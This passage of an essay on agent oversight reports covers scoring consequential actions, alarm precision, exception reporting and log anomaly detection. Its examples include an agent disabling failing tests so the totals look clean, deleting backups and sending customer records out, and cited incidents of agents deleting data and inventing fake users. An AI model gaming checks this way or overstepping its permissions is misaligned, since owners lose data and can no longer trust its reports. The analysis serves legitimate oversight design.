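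The test of VibeTrace, a tool by Yan and colleagues, came closer to measuring how well people find problems in a run. VibeTrace divides a run into cards, one for each subtask, and each card opens into a diagram of individual actions with failed ones in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five with VibeTrace's diagrams and five with the plain terminal record. Some questions were about where an error had occurred or what had caused it. With the diagrams, accuracy was 95% and the average time was 44.0 seconds, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds without them.

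In a separate trial with eight experienced users, the red marks helped one user find out why an agent hadn't produced the web page he had asked for, which was meant to compare two interface techniques. Three red marks led him to a rate limit on web searches, which had done no lasting harm, and to two failures that explained the missing page. The agent had no permission to write files. It first tried to write all its notes with a single command, which the computer rejected as too long, and then called the writing tool it didn't have.

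All of these failures were operations the computer refused. The four consequential actions in the overnight run all went through without a technical failure, so none of them would be shown in red. Yan and colleagues also tested short excerpts with a question attached, and choosing an excerpt already solves most of the problem of where to look.

Suh and colleagues studied runs more like the shop's, which averaged 84 minutes and about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other outputs. Atlas draws each run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Branches show the directions that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the reader can open each one to see why. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer, both on topics of their own. Their median rating of how well they could understand the agent's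 decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without. Their median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without.

The ordinary workspace contained the same postponed and rejected directions, but they were buried in the agent's long narration and people often missed them. This supports the rule about the bottom layer, since moving the information up made people feel able to use it. But these are ratings from people who had just tried the tool, and Suh and colleagues state that the study does not show that Atlas helps people verify results more accurately. Three of the 14 participants also found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace.

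During the week of free use, the agent's chat summary led one researcher to believe that an experiment had run successfully. The tree, one layer away in the same product, showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Someone who read only the chat would have carried on with a false result.

### The last line of a NASA slide

A report can show its readers a fact but put it in the wrong layer. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage during the flight, and managers concluded that the shuttle was safe to land. It broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report devoted a full page to one of the slides from the engineers' briefing.

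The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". It had eleven short sentences below the title, at six levels of importance marked by bullets and dashes. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and the volume in the tests as 3. The engineers were using a damage model on an object about 640 times larger than those in its test data (later analysis put the figure at 400). Edward Tufte, an expert in information design at Yale whose analysis the Board reproduced, pointed out that the title was also misleading, because "Conservatism" described the choice of test models but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the shuttle had a margin of safety.

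By the definition used here, the slide was complete on this point because it included the vital number, but it put that number in the last line. A reader who took the title as the summary and the lower lines as supporting detail would have had no reason to read that far. Tufte suggested a title that would have stated the problem: "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models."

The slide had further layers above it. The engineers shortened the briefing to 40 minutes to fit the schedule, and the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions, got a three-minute version. The Board observed that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through an organisation, and that weak warnings can disappear in the process. Each person who shortens an account works from the version just below, so a fact that ranks last in one layer is the easiest to cut from the next. An agent's report can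 fail in the same way if a model writes the stages from the step list and then writes the outcome from the stages alone.

The slide's contribution to the disaster is disputed, and Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that not everyone accepts Tufte's analysis. The Board also described other causes. Managers refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, the people running the damage model were working for the first time without guidance from more experienced colleagues, and worried emails never reached the decision-makers. Recordings of the management meetings also showed a rush to the leader's existing conclusion that there was no "safety-of-flight" issue. A blunter title could have changed the outcome only if someone in those three minutes had been willing to act on it.

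## Marking the steps with the largest consequences

The Columbia slide included the vital number but ranked it below everything else. The same problem can occur in an agent's report unless its designer has a rule that software can apply to the log to rank actions by how much they matter.

### Five properties and a score

Five properties determine how consequential an action is:

- Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and for how long. The shop can undo an edit if it keeps old versions of its files, but it can't restore a backup after deleting the only copy.
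- Reach is whether the effects stay within the systems that the task concerns. Action 431 sent customer records to a company the shop doesn't control.
- Size of loss is what the shop would lose in money, data or working time if the action were wrong.
- Authority is the level of permission the action relies on. Changing a data-retention setting usually takes an administrator's rights.
- Departure from the instruction is how far the action goes beyond what the owner asked for. Moving records to a new database requires copying them, but not deleting old backups.

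Software can often determine an action's reversibility, reach and authority from the log, using the type of command, the address contacted and the account used. The other two depend on the shop's business and on what the owner meant. A simple filter might look only for irreversible commands, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found to be 0.3% of actions in real coding sessions. But in the overnight run, that filter would flag only action 305.

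The properties feed into a score:

*score = chance that the action is wrong × cost if it is wrong × chance that nothing later catches it in time*

The result is an expected loss. Engineers rank possible machine faults in a similar way, using failure mode and effects analysis. Departure from the instruction makes an error more likely, while reach and size of loss increase the harm it would do. Irreversibility makes it more likely that any later check will come too late. Authority can increase both the likelihood of an error and its harm, because a mistake made with an administrator's rights can affect more of the system.

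This table scores the four key actions and an ordinary edit that renames a field on a web page. All the inputs are invented.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Chance nothing catches it in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | 3% | $500 | 10% | $1.50 |
| 212, disables 12 tests | 50% | $4,000 | 50% | $1,000 |
| 305, deletes old backups | 10% | $20,000 | 100% | $2,000 |
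| 431, sends customer records out | 30% | $50,000 | 100% | $15,000 |
| 588, shortens data retention | 40% | $10,000 | 50% | $2,000 |

The inputs are guesses, but the gap between the ordinary edit's score and the others is so large that bad guesses wouldn't close it. If all three inputs for action 212 were eight times too high, it would still score $1.95. The order of actions 212, 305 and 588 is much less certain. Someone also has to choose the costs, and the company that sells the agent might choose different costs than the shop would.

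A single score also doesn't show what the owner can still do about an action. Actions 305 and 588 have the same score, but the backups from action 305 are gone, while the owner can reverse the retention change from action 588 in a minute if the system hasn't yet erased anything. The owner should therefore deal with action 588 first. Action 431 is in between, since the owner can't recall the records but can ask the outside company to delete them. A report should show next to each score whether the action can still be undone, and by when.

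### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the filter flags 90% of the consequential actions and 5% of the others. On average, it will flag 3.6 of the four consequential actions and about 30 of the other 596. Only 11% of the roughly 33 flags will be on consequential actions, although the filter classifies about 95% of all actions correctly.

In general, if a share *b* of actions is consequential, the filter's recall is *r* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then

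*precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))*

When *b* is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator, so raising recall from 90% to 99% would lift precision only from 11% to 12%. To make half of the flags correct at 90% recall, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.6%.

A filter with low precision is still useful, but it uses up the owner's time. Reading 33 flagged actions for 90 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and the owner has 30. An owner who reads 20 of them in no particular order has a 49% chance of catching a given error. That is barely better than the 45% chance with the earlier filter, which flagged only 20 actions but had a recall of 50%. Reading all 33 for 54 seconds each raises the chance to 67%, based on the search-theory curve where a 90-second reading has a 90% chance of success. Sorting the flags by score would also help, because the owner could spend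 more time on the top few.

Breast cancer screening has a similar base rate and has long used computer assistance. In one group of a large Swedish trial, doctors diagnosed cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women at screening or in the next two years, compared with 6.7 consequential actions per 1,000 in the overnight run. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in that group for further tests and found 338 cancers, so about 70% of the recalled women did not have cancer. Screening programmes accept this because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

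### What a mark does to everything without one

These calculations assume that a highlight has no effect on how people read the rest of the log, but research for the US Army suggests that it does. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them military, searched a virtual landscape for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on a simulated helmet display pointed to half of these targets. In one trial in ten, the landscape also contained a nuclear device, close to a tank or a soldier. The device had higher contrast than the other targets, and participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, but no arrow ever pointed to it.

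The arrows made participants much faster at finding the targets. But participants found the device 53% of the time when it was near a tank, which always had an arrow, compared with 72% when it was near a soldier, which never had one. The researchers attributed this to the arrow drawing attention away from everything else. Part of the gap may simply be because a trial ended as soon as someone reported a target, and the arrow led people to the tank quickly, so they spent less time looking around. The shop's owner could miss an error for either reason, by going straight to the highlighted actions and stopping there.

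Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied how professional mammogram readers are affected when software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays is wrong. A British trial had found that the marks made no significant difference to readers' average accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues put together 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 11, and put no mark on the other nine. Twenty readers judged the cases with the marks, and 19 others judged them without.

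| Cancers, by what the software did | Found by readers with marks | Found by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

Even readers without marks found fewer than half of the nine unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray. Without those six, readers with marks found 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without marks found 54%. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. They had also deliberately filled the set with cancers that the software had missed. The results therefore don't show how much harm the marks did in ordinary practice.

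They suggest how the harm can arise. The software averaged about two marks per case, many of them false alarms, so readers may have learned that a case with no marks was probably healthy. That was a fairly good rule in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers and between six and eleven unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. Readers may not have noticed the change. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

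This could happen to the shop's owner too. After months of harmless unflagged actions, the owner would reasonably stop worrying about them. If the agent then takes on a new kind of work and the filter starts missing more, the report will look cleaner than usual. Telling people to read for themselves first may not be enough to prevent this. Alberdi and colleagues used the earlier trial's instructions, which told readers to look at the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the marks.

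### The Swedish trial

The software in those studies is more than twenty years old, and newer programs are much better at finding cancers. The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested one of them, Transpara, on women who attended routine screening in 2021 and 2022. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

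Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations that scored 8 or more. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they limited the marks because too many might disturb the reading or increase false positives. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but had to read each examination without the marks before turning them on.

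In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost identical false-positive rates. They did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and include some that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University, which ran the trial, gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with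 AI to 18% more. However, the trial had set out to show only that the AI group would not have over 20% more. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

These results show that ranking cases by risk can save a lot of work without making screening worse. The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the AI group caught earlier, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues think the extra detections matter because most were small invasive cancers and the lowest-grade type did not increase.

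The AI group had both scores and marks, so the trial can't separate their effects. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, pooled studies by how they used the AI. Screening that used scores to decide who read what found about as many cancers as ordinary screening (a ratio of 1.02) and recalled 11% fewer women. In two American studies, single radiologists who saw marks while reading found 31% more cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 10% fewer to 91% more. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, includes a more precise Korean study, in which radiologists reading alone with AI support found 13.8% more cancers and recalls did not change significantly. So marks can help, at least when the software behind them is good. But modern AI can still bias radiologists. Inside Precision Medicine describes research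 in which AI suggestions made their readings less accurate.

The trial differs most from the overnight run in how much people read. Each examination in the AI group had at least one human reading, and the average was 1.15, compared with 2.07 in the control group. The trial therefore supports using scores to decide which cases get a second human reading, but not leaving 580 of 600 actions unread, as the shop's owner would with a filter that highlights 20.

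*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* estimated that radiologists would have missed seven cancers, about a tenth of the total, if they had not read the 53% of examinations that the software scored 5 or less. An expert panel judged six of the seven to be clearly visible, so a person who looked would probably have seen most of them. This is another reason for the owner to spend a few minutes on randomly chosen actions. Skipping low scores would be safer with a much lower cut-off, since the 19% of examinations that scored 1 or 2 contained no cancers.

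A filter for agents would also be harder to build. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results to confirm the cancers. There is no comparable test for whether deleting the old backups was a mistake, because the answer may depend on what the owner wanted.

### Harm without a harmful step

A filter that scores one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose the agent had sent the customer records in 100 equal batches instead of a single request. Each batch would score $150, so a filter that flags anything above $500 would flag none of them. A filter that ranks actions would instead fill most of the owner's 20 places with these batches. Both problems go away if the software scores similar actions together, for instance by adding up the records sent to each outside address.

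Adding actions up doesn't help when they are of different kinds. The agent might turn off an alert email that keeps interrupting its work, postpone a password's expiry, and create a temporary account for testing. Each change has an innocent explanation and might get a low score, but together they could let an intruder in without anyone noticing.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay for Tech Policy Press, argues that oversight has a general weakness, which is that people approve individual operations but the harm appears in the outcome. A record might show 47 approvals without showing where they led. Huang's examples include an agent made by the company Replit, which deleted 1,206 records about executives from an entrepreneur's database and then invented 4,000 fake users, and an Amazon coding tool that deleted and recreated a cloud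 environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Neither is a very good example of harm that accumulates, because each included a deletion that should have scored high on its own. The argument is still plausible, but it needs better examples.

Huang points to tools that ask users to approve the desired end state before the agent starts work. A report could apply the same idea after the run by comparing the shop's settings, accounts and data with their state beforehand. The alert, the password and the temporary account would appear together in a short list of changes, instead of hundreds of actions apart. The owner would still have to realise that the combination was dangerous.

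Scoring logged actions also misses steps the agent should have taken but didn't. If the shop expected a fresh backup before the copying started and the agent never made one, the log has no entry to score. The owner can list the required steps before the run, and the report then gives the action number for each or states that the log contains no such action. A missing backup can have a score too, based on the chance that the shop will need it, the harm from not having it, and the chance that someone makes one in time. Software that compares each run with earlier ones might detect a missing step that nobody had listed, if the earlier runs were similar enough.

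### When too much is marked

Designers have a reason to flag too much. If the filter misses an action that leaks customer data, people will blame the designer, but an unnecessary flag takes only a little of the reader's time. Designers are therefore likely to add a rule after each new incident, and few people will want to be responsible for removing one.

Suppose the designer loosens the filter until its recall rises from 90% to 98% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. It now flags about 123 actions, only 3% of them consequential, and the owner has less than 15 seconds to review each. The filter misses fewer consequential actions, but on the same search-theory curve, the chance of catching a given error falls from 67% to about 31%.

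One remedy is to limit the number of marks in advance. In MASAI, Transpara's marks could appear on only about 30% of examinations, and a label for extra-high risk went to the top 1%. A designer who gave that label to 1% of the actions in the overnight run could use it six times. A new rule can then add a flag only by replacing a weaker one, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

If the agent takes 40 consequential actions and a fixed limit gives the report room for only 20, the top layer leaves out half of them, and the report looks the same as it would after a normal run. The report should therefore also state how many actions scored above a set amount, such as $500. That number would be four for the night of the migration. An owner who saw 40 would know that half an hour was not enough for the review.

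## Reporting by exception, and averages that hide single failures

A report that counts the actions scoring above $500 uses management by exception, in which a manager sets limits in advance, hears about whatever falls outside them, and otherwise leaves the work alone. An owner who reviews an agent this way reads the exceptions closely and sees the rest of the run only as a few totals, if at all. A failure can fall within the limits and then be hidden in the totals.

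In *Shop Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described managers "fairly swamped" by letters and reports, who believed that initialling each one kept them in touch with the business. Under his "exception principle", the manager would instead get only short, comparative summaries, after an assistant had gone through them and pointed out every departure from past averages or standards, including the unusually good ones. Lester Bittel later wrote a book about the method, *Management by exception* (1964).

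Taylor's summaries still covered every element of the business, but some later versions of reporting by exception dropped that requirement. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), quote Earl Wiener's 1988 advice to leave managers alone "as long as things are going well" and not send them messages about normal conditions. A manager who gets no messages has to infer that a department performed as usual, which Taylor's manager could read in the summary.

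### When silence can mean normal

Reporting by exception is safe only if someone can set the right limits in advance, failures cross those limits, and the absence of a report reliably means that nothing went wrong. All three conditions are hard to meet in agent runs.

Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, pointed out that managing by exception requires defining an exception, and complained that writers on management had said very little about what one is. Lewis defined it as a significant change with an identifiable cause. The shop could apply this definition to its nightly maintenance. If the agent usually makes three network requests a night, 30 would be a significant change. But the migration happens only once, so it has no past average and its limits have to come from a plan.

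*A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception* (2022), a formal model of budgeting, supports setting limits at the planning stage, when the organisation has time to think, so that managers don't have to retrieve the plan's details later. This works less well when an agent chooses its own steps during the run. An executive at the networking company Extreme Networks gives an invented example in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. An agent repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes, all broader than intended. Its constraints don't require it to flag them, so the person who reads the logs in the morning assumes all is well.

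Even a sensible limit may measure the wrong thing. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, a disturbance in the process, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is handling it badly or soon will be. On the night of the migration, the 12 failing tests were an anomaly, of a kind that a good agent would often encounter and fix. The owner needs to know that this agent disabled the tests instead. A limit on failing tests would not reveal this, because disabling a test removes it from the count. Taylor also relied on records that workers wrote themselves, but he could refuse to enter their pay until the cards were correct. The shop has no similar leverage over an agent, so its software should check the limits against the log, not the agent's own report.

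The warning also has to arrive early enough to be useful. Dekker and Woods ran an exercise on a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher discussed what to do about an aircraft that had lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, where two streams of traffic crossed. Taking control of all the incoming aircraft early seemed excessive, controlling only a few seemed dangerous, and waiting for better evidence would leave less time to act. One controller asked, "do we have to do anything?", and the group agreed on no plan.

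This was a small exercise with static radar pictures and no hard time limit, so it can't show how often controllers would fail in practice. But the dilemma it exposed also applies to alarms. Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm set to go off when a measurement crosses a threshold typically comes too early to be meaningful or too late to be useful. If the shop's software alerted the owner to every network request, it would send ten messages overnight, mostly about harmless ones. If it waited until it could confirm a leak, the customer records would already be gone.

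Silence can also mean that the checking software has stopped working. Suppose a consequential error occurs on one night in ten, and the limits catch 90% of such errors and never raise a false alarm. After a night with no report, the chance of an error is then 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. If the software also crashes unnoticed on one night in five, the chance rises to 3.0%. It is 10% on the nights when the software crashes, but the owner can't tell those nights from others with no report.

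### Three totals that hide a failure

A roll-up is a single figure or status that combines many separate results. People like to set limits for roll-ups because one success rate is easier to watch than a thousand tasks.

A roll-up can mislead when its denominator changes. If all 1,200 tests pass before a migration and the agent removes 12 that fail afterwards, the result goes from 1,200 of 1,200 passing to 1,188 of 1,188. Both rates are 100%, so a rule that flags anything lower produces no warning. If the agent had kept the 12 failing tests, the rate would have been 99% and the owner would have been warned. Showing the counts exposes the change, unless the agent also adds 12 trivial tests to bring the total back to 1,200. To detect that, software has to compare the tests by name and report that 1,188 are the same, 12 are gone and 12 are new.

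The mix of work can change too. Suppose the shop gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month, and more of them are easy this month than last.

| | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 490 of 500 (98%) | 873 of 900 (97%) |
| Hard tasks | 410 of 500 (82%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| All tasks | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 943 of 1,000 (94.3%) |

The agent got worse at both kinds of task, yet its overall success rate rose by 4.3 percentage points. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall rate is an average weighted by each group's share of the work:

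*overall rate = easy share × easy rate + hard share × hard rate*

With last month's shares, this month's overall rate would be 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 70%, or 83.5%. The agent's decline therefore lowered the overall rate by 6.5 points, and the shift to easier work raised it by 10.8.

An owner can use the 94.3% to see how much of the month's work succeeded, but not to decide whether to trust the agent with more hard tasks. A count of failures on hard tasks would also mislead the owner on that decision, because it fell from 90 to 30. Someone also has to label the tasks as easy or hard before the work starts. If the agent labeled them afterwards, it could raise its success rate on easy tasks by moving the failed ones into the hard group.

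A high success rate can also hide one very large loss. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. The first succeeds at 990 (99%). Nine of its failures cost $20 each to redo, but in the tenth it sends customer records to the wrong company, which costs $50,000. The second succeeds at only 950 (95%), and each of its 50 failures costs $20. The first agent's failures cost $50,180 in total, and the second's cost $1,000. The first agent's average loss, about $50 per task, hides the problem almost as well, because a thousand small mistakes could produce the same average.

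The large loss may not have happened yet. If one task in 1,000 leads to a loss like this, the chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without one is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. More than a third of the shops that use such an agent would therefore have no such loss on record after 1,000 tasks.

### Status reports that turn green on the way up

In a large organisation, people combine the results of many runs for a manager, who may combine them again for someone more senior. Evidence from software projects suggests that reports often become more positive as they move up. In *Project Status Reports*, the software consultant Scott Ambler calls this "green shifting", after the traffic-light colours in many status reports. On one project he worked on, the team clearly reported serious problems. The project manager wrote that the team found the project challenging, and his own manager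 wrote that the team enjoyed its challenges. The status had changed from red to yellow to green by the time it reached the head of IT.

Research finds the same tendency as in that anecdote. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Mark Keil and three colleagues, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014) summarises more than a decade of studies. For one of them, Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so more than 40% of the reports made the project look better than it was. If two managers in turn each softened 40% of the bad reports they received, independently of each other, only 36% of those reports would reach the top unchanged. The real share could be lower, because managers have the most reason to soften the worst news.

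Managers can also make honest mistakes about a project's status. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) combines these mistakes with deliberate slant in a probability model. Together they can put the reported status very far from the true one, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the slant. Better measurement alone might therefore leave much of the gap.

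Researchers have also studied why people misreport. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, employees were less likely to report a possible problem if they felt responsible for it or thought there was still time to fix it. In a survey of about 250 people working on state government projects, risk-takers and people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies and found more bias in projects that were large, important or lacking in controls.

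These findings are about people, so they apply most directly to the staff who choose an agent, set it up and vouch for it to their managers. Project status is also partly a matter of judgement, which makes it easier to slant than a count of passing tests, though someone still chooses which count goes at the top of the report.

Stricter auditing may not solve the problem. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, found that some project teams saw their auditors' scrutiny as unfair and responded with defensive reporting. The auditors took this as deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which deepened the distrust. Software that takes exceptions straight from a log should avoid part of this cycle, because nobody has to volunteer the bad news.

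Someone still has to act on a reported problem. Outside consultants warned in late March 2013 of many of the problems with HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, and some senior White House officials heard about the warning in April, but the site still failed at its launch in October. Some lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track.

### Repairing the totals without flooding the reader

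A report can keep its totals short and still include what they leave out. The table has rewritten versions of the misleading figures above and of an empty exception report from the night of the migration.

| Roll-up | Repaired version |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | 1,188 of 1,200 tests pass. The agent disabled the other 12 (action 212). |
| Success rate up to 94.3% | Easy tasks: 873 of 900 (97%, was 98%). Hard tasks: 70 of 100 (70%, was 82%). |
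| 99% success | 990 of 1,000 tasks succeeded. Average loss $50; largest loss $50,000, from customer records sent to the wrong company. |
| No exceptions | All 10 network requests went to approved addresses. The software did not check what the requests contained. |

The first two repairs are to report every percentage with its count and denominator, and to report groups with different success rates separately. The third is to put the worst case beside the average and identify the failure so the owner can look it up. But the worst case is only the worst so far, and a new agent with no large losses may just have been lucky.

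The last repair replaces silence with a statement of what the software checked and found normal. If the statement shows that nobody checked the contents of the requests, the owner has a reason to open one, even though the outside service's address is on the approved list. If the checking software crashes, the statement will be missing, so the owner can tell that night from a quiet one. The unusually good results Taylor describes also belong in the report. If tests that normally take 40 minutes finish in four, the agent may have found a faster method or skipped most of them.

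A fuller report could leave the owner as swamped as Taylor's manager. In Dekker and Woods's exercise, participants considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance. One controller said of hearing these announcements while busy with an emergency, "I couldn't care less!" Staff who monitor large computer systems have long struggled with too many alarms.

The repairs differ in how much reading they add. Denominators and worst cases lengthen lines that the owner would read anyway. The statement of normal results grows with the number of kinds of check, so ten lines could cover a run of 600 actions or one of 6,000. Exceptions take far longer to review, because the owner has to open and judge each one. At seven minutes each, the four from the migration take up nearly all of the half hour. It therefore makes sense to shorten the list of exceptions first, for instance by reporting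 40 failed requests to the same address as one line with a count.

A theoretical model by Mosenhauer supports going further and withholding information. If a manager overreacts to unusual events, a firm may do better by not passing on some useful signals, even when sending them costs nothing. This could apply to an owner who cancels the agent's work after every odd message. But in the studies of agent review, people accepted wrong results more often than they overreacted to harmless ones, so the argument for withholding is weaker here.

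People stop reading a statement of normal results when it is the same every morning. Comparing each result with the usual one, as Taylor insisted, may help, since "10 network requests, usually 3" gives the owner something new to notice. But the statement can list only the checks that someone thought to write, so the owner still needs to read a few unflagged actions at random.

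## Finding unusual events in logs: the experience of IT operations

Operations teams, who keep computer systems running, also look for faults that no written check covers. Many of their tools learn what a log looks like in normal operation and flag anything that differs. An agent's log is a machine log too, so the shop could try the same method on its overnight run.

### From raw lines to one message

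The program first parses each line, separating the fixed wording from the values that change. In an example from *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017), "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance". The fixed part is called a template, and a huge log can contain very few of them. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses a public log from HDFS, software that stores files across many machines, in which roughly 11 million entries come from 29 templates.

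A server does many jobs at once and their log lines are mixed together, so the program next sorts the lines by job, using identifiers such as the number of a stored file block. It then counts the templates in each job or keeps them in order. Counts are enough to detect that a job opened a file twice and closed it once, but detecting that it closed the file before writing to it requires the order.

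DeepLog is a neural network that learns the order of templates from logs of normal operation, treating them much like words in a sentence. Given the last few templates, it estimates the probability of each possible next one and flags a line whose template is not among the most likely few. It accepts several because more than one can be normal. After a program tries to reach another machine, for example, the next line might report that the program is waiting or that it has connected. A separate model for each template checks the values, such as the number of seconds a step took. If an operator marks a flag as a false alarm, DeepLog can adjust to accept that pattern in future, so dismissing a real fault would teach it to stop flagging that kind of fault.

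One fault can trigger hundreds of flags, so the software also groups similar entries. One such program, LogCluster, greatly reduces the number of logs that people have to examine, according to *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025). A report on an agent run can similarly list 40 failed requests to one address on a single line with a count.

The last step is a short summary for that person, and language models have started to write it. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviewed 145 papers on language models and logs. About two thirds of the work was on parsing and detecting anomalies, and most of the work on summaries was recent. Language models can recognise the same failure in different wording, and can read a log alongside support tickets and code. But their input length is limited, and they may invent details that mislead whoever is handling the fault.

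Each step shortens the log by discarding something. If the parser turns action 431 of the overnight run into "Sent request to *", its entry looks the same as those for the other nine network requests. Only a check on the values behind the "*" could reveal that this request carried real customer records.

### Rare events and important ones

Suppose the shop trains a program like DeepLog on the agent's earlier work. The agent has just read a settings file, and the program estimates what the agent will do next. The probabilities here are invented.

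| Possible next action | Probability | Flagged if it happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the settings file | 55% | No |
| Read another file | 30% | No |
| Run the tests | 12% | No |
| Repeat a network request that already succeeded | 0.1% | Yes |

The program accepts the three most likely actions, so it flags the repeated request, which at worst would cause a duplicate $5 fee. Action 588 shortened the data-retention period, but it was an edit to a settings file, so the program would rank it as the most likely action and accept it.

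Rarity is at best a sign that an action is wrong, and the expected-loss score also depends on the cost of a mistake and on later checks. Even with a 30% chance of being wrong and no later check, the repeated request scores $1.50, compared with $2,000 for action 588.

Real logs have a similar gap. Xiao and colleagues also used the log of Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer. They divided it into windows of 100 lines and counted a window as anomalous if it contained at least one alert. In the last 30% of the log, 1,222 templates appeared that the parser had not seen before, but 44.5% of the anomalous windows contained none of them. A rule that flagged every new kind of line would have missed those windows.

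Rare events still deserve some of the reader's time. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in a set of agent runs. Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors, and about 44% of errors in that group had little impact. Failures of outside services were much less common but could be catastrophic. An anomaly detector can also flag an event that no rule describes. The shop could therefore fill most of the owner's 20 places with high-scoring actions and keep two or three for unusual ones.

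### Benchmarks that repeat themselves

Du and colleagues reported almost 100% accuracy on the HDFS log after training DeepLog on less than 1% of its entries. Later research gives reason to doubt that such scores carry over to new situations. The log contains 575,061 jobs but only 589 different patterns of how often each template occurs in a job. When Xiao and colleagues split the jobs at random into training and test sets, 99.95% of the test jobs matched a pattern in the training set.

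They then made the tests harder. For HDFS, they kept all jobs with the same pattern on one side of the split, so the test contained only new patterns. For Blue Gene/L, they trained on the earlier part of the log and tested on the later part. The table shows F1 scores for three of their six methods. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | HDFS, random split | HDFS, new patterns | Blue Gene/L, random split | Blue Gene/L, later period |
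|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical formula (logistic regression) on counts | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Neural network of DeepLog's type on sequences | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) on the wording of templates | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

The near-perfect scores mostly measured whether a program could recognise patterns it had already seen. The simplest method did best on new patterns in one log, and a more complex method did best on the later period of the other log, so neither result would help much in choosing a method for a third system.

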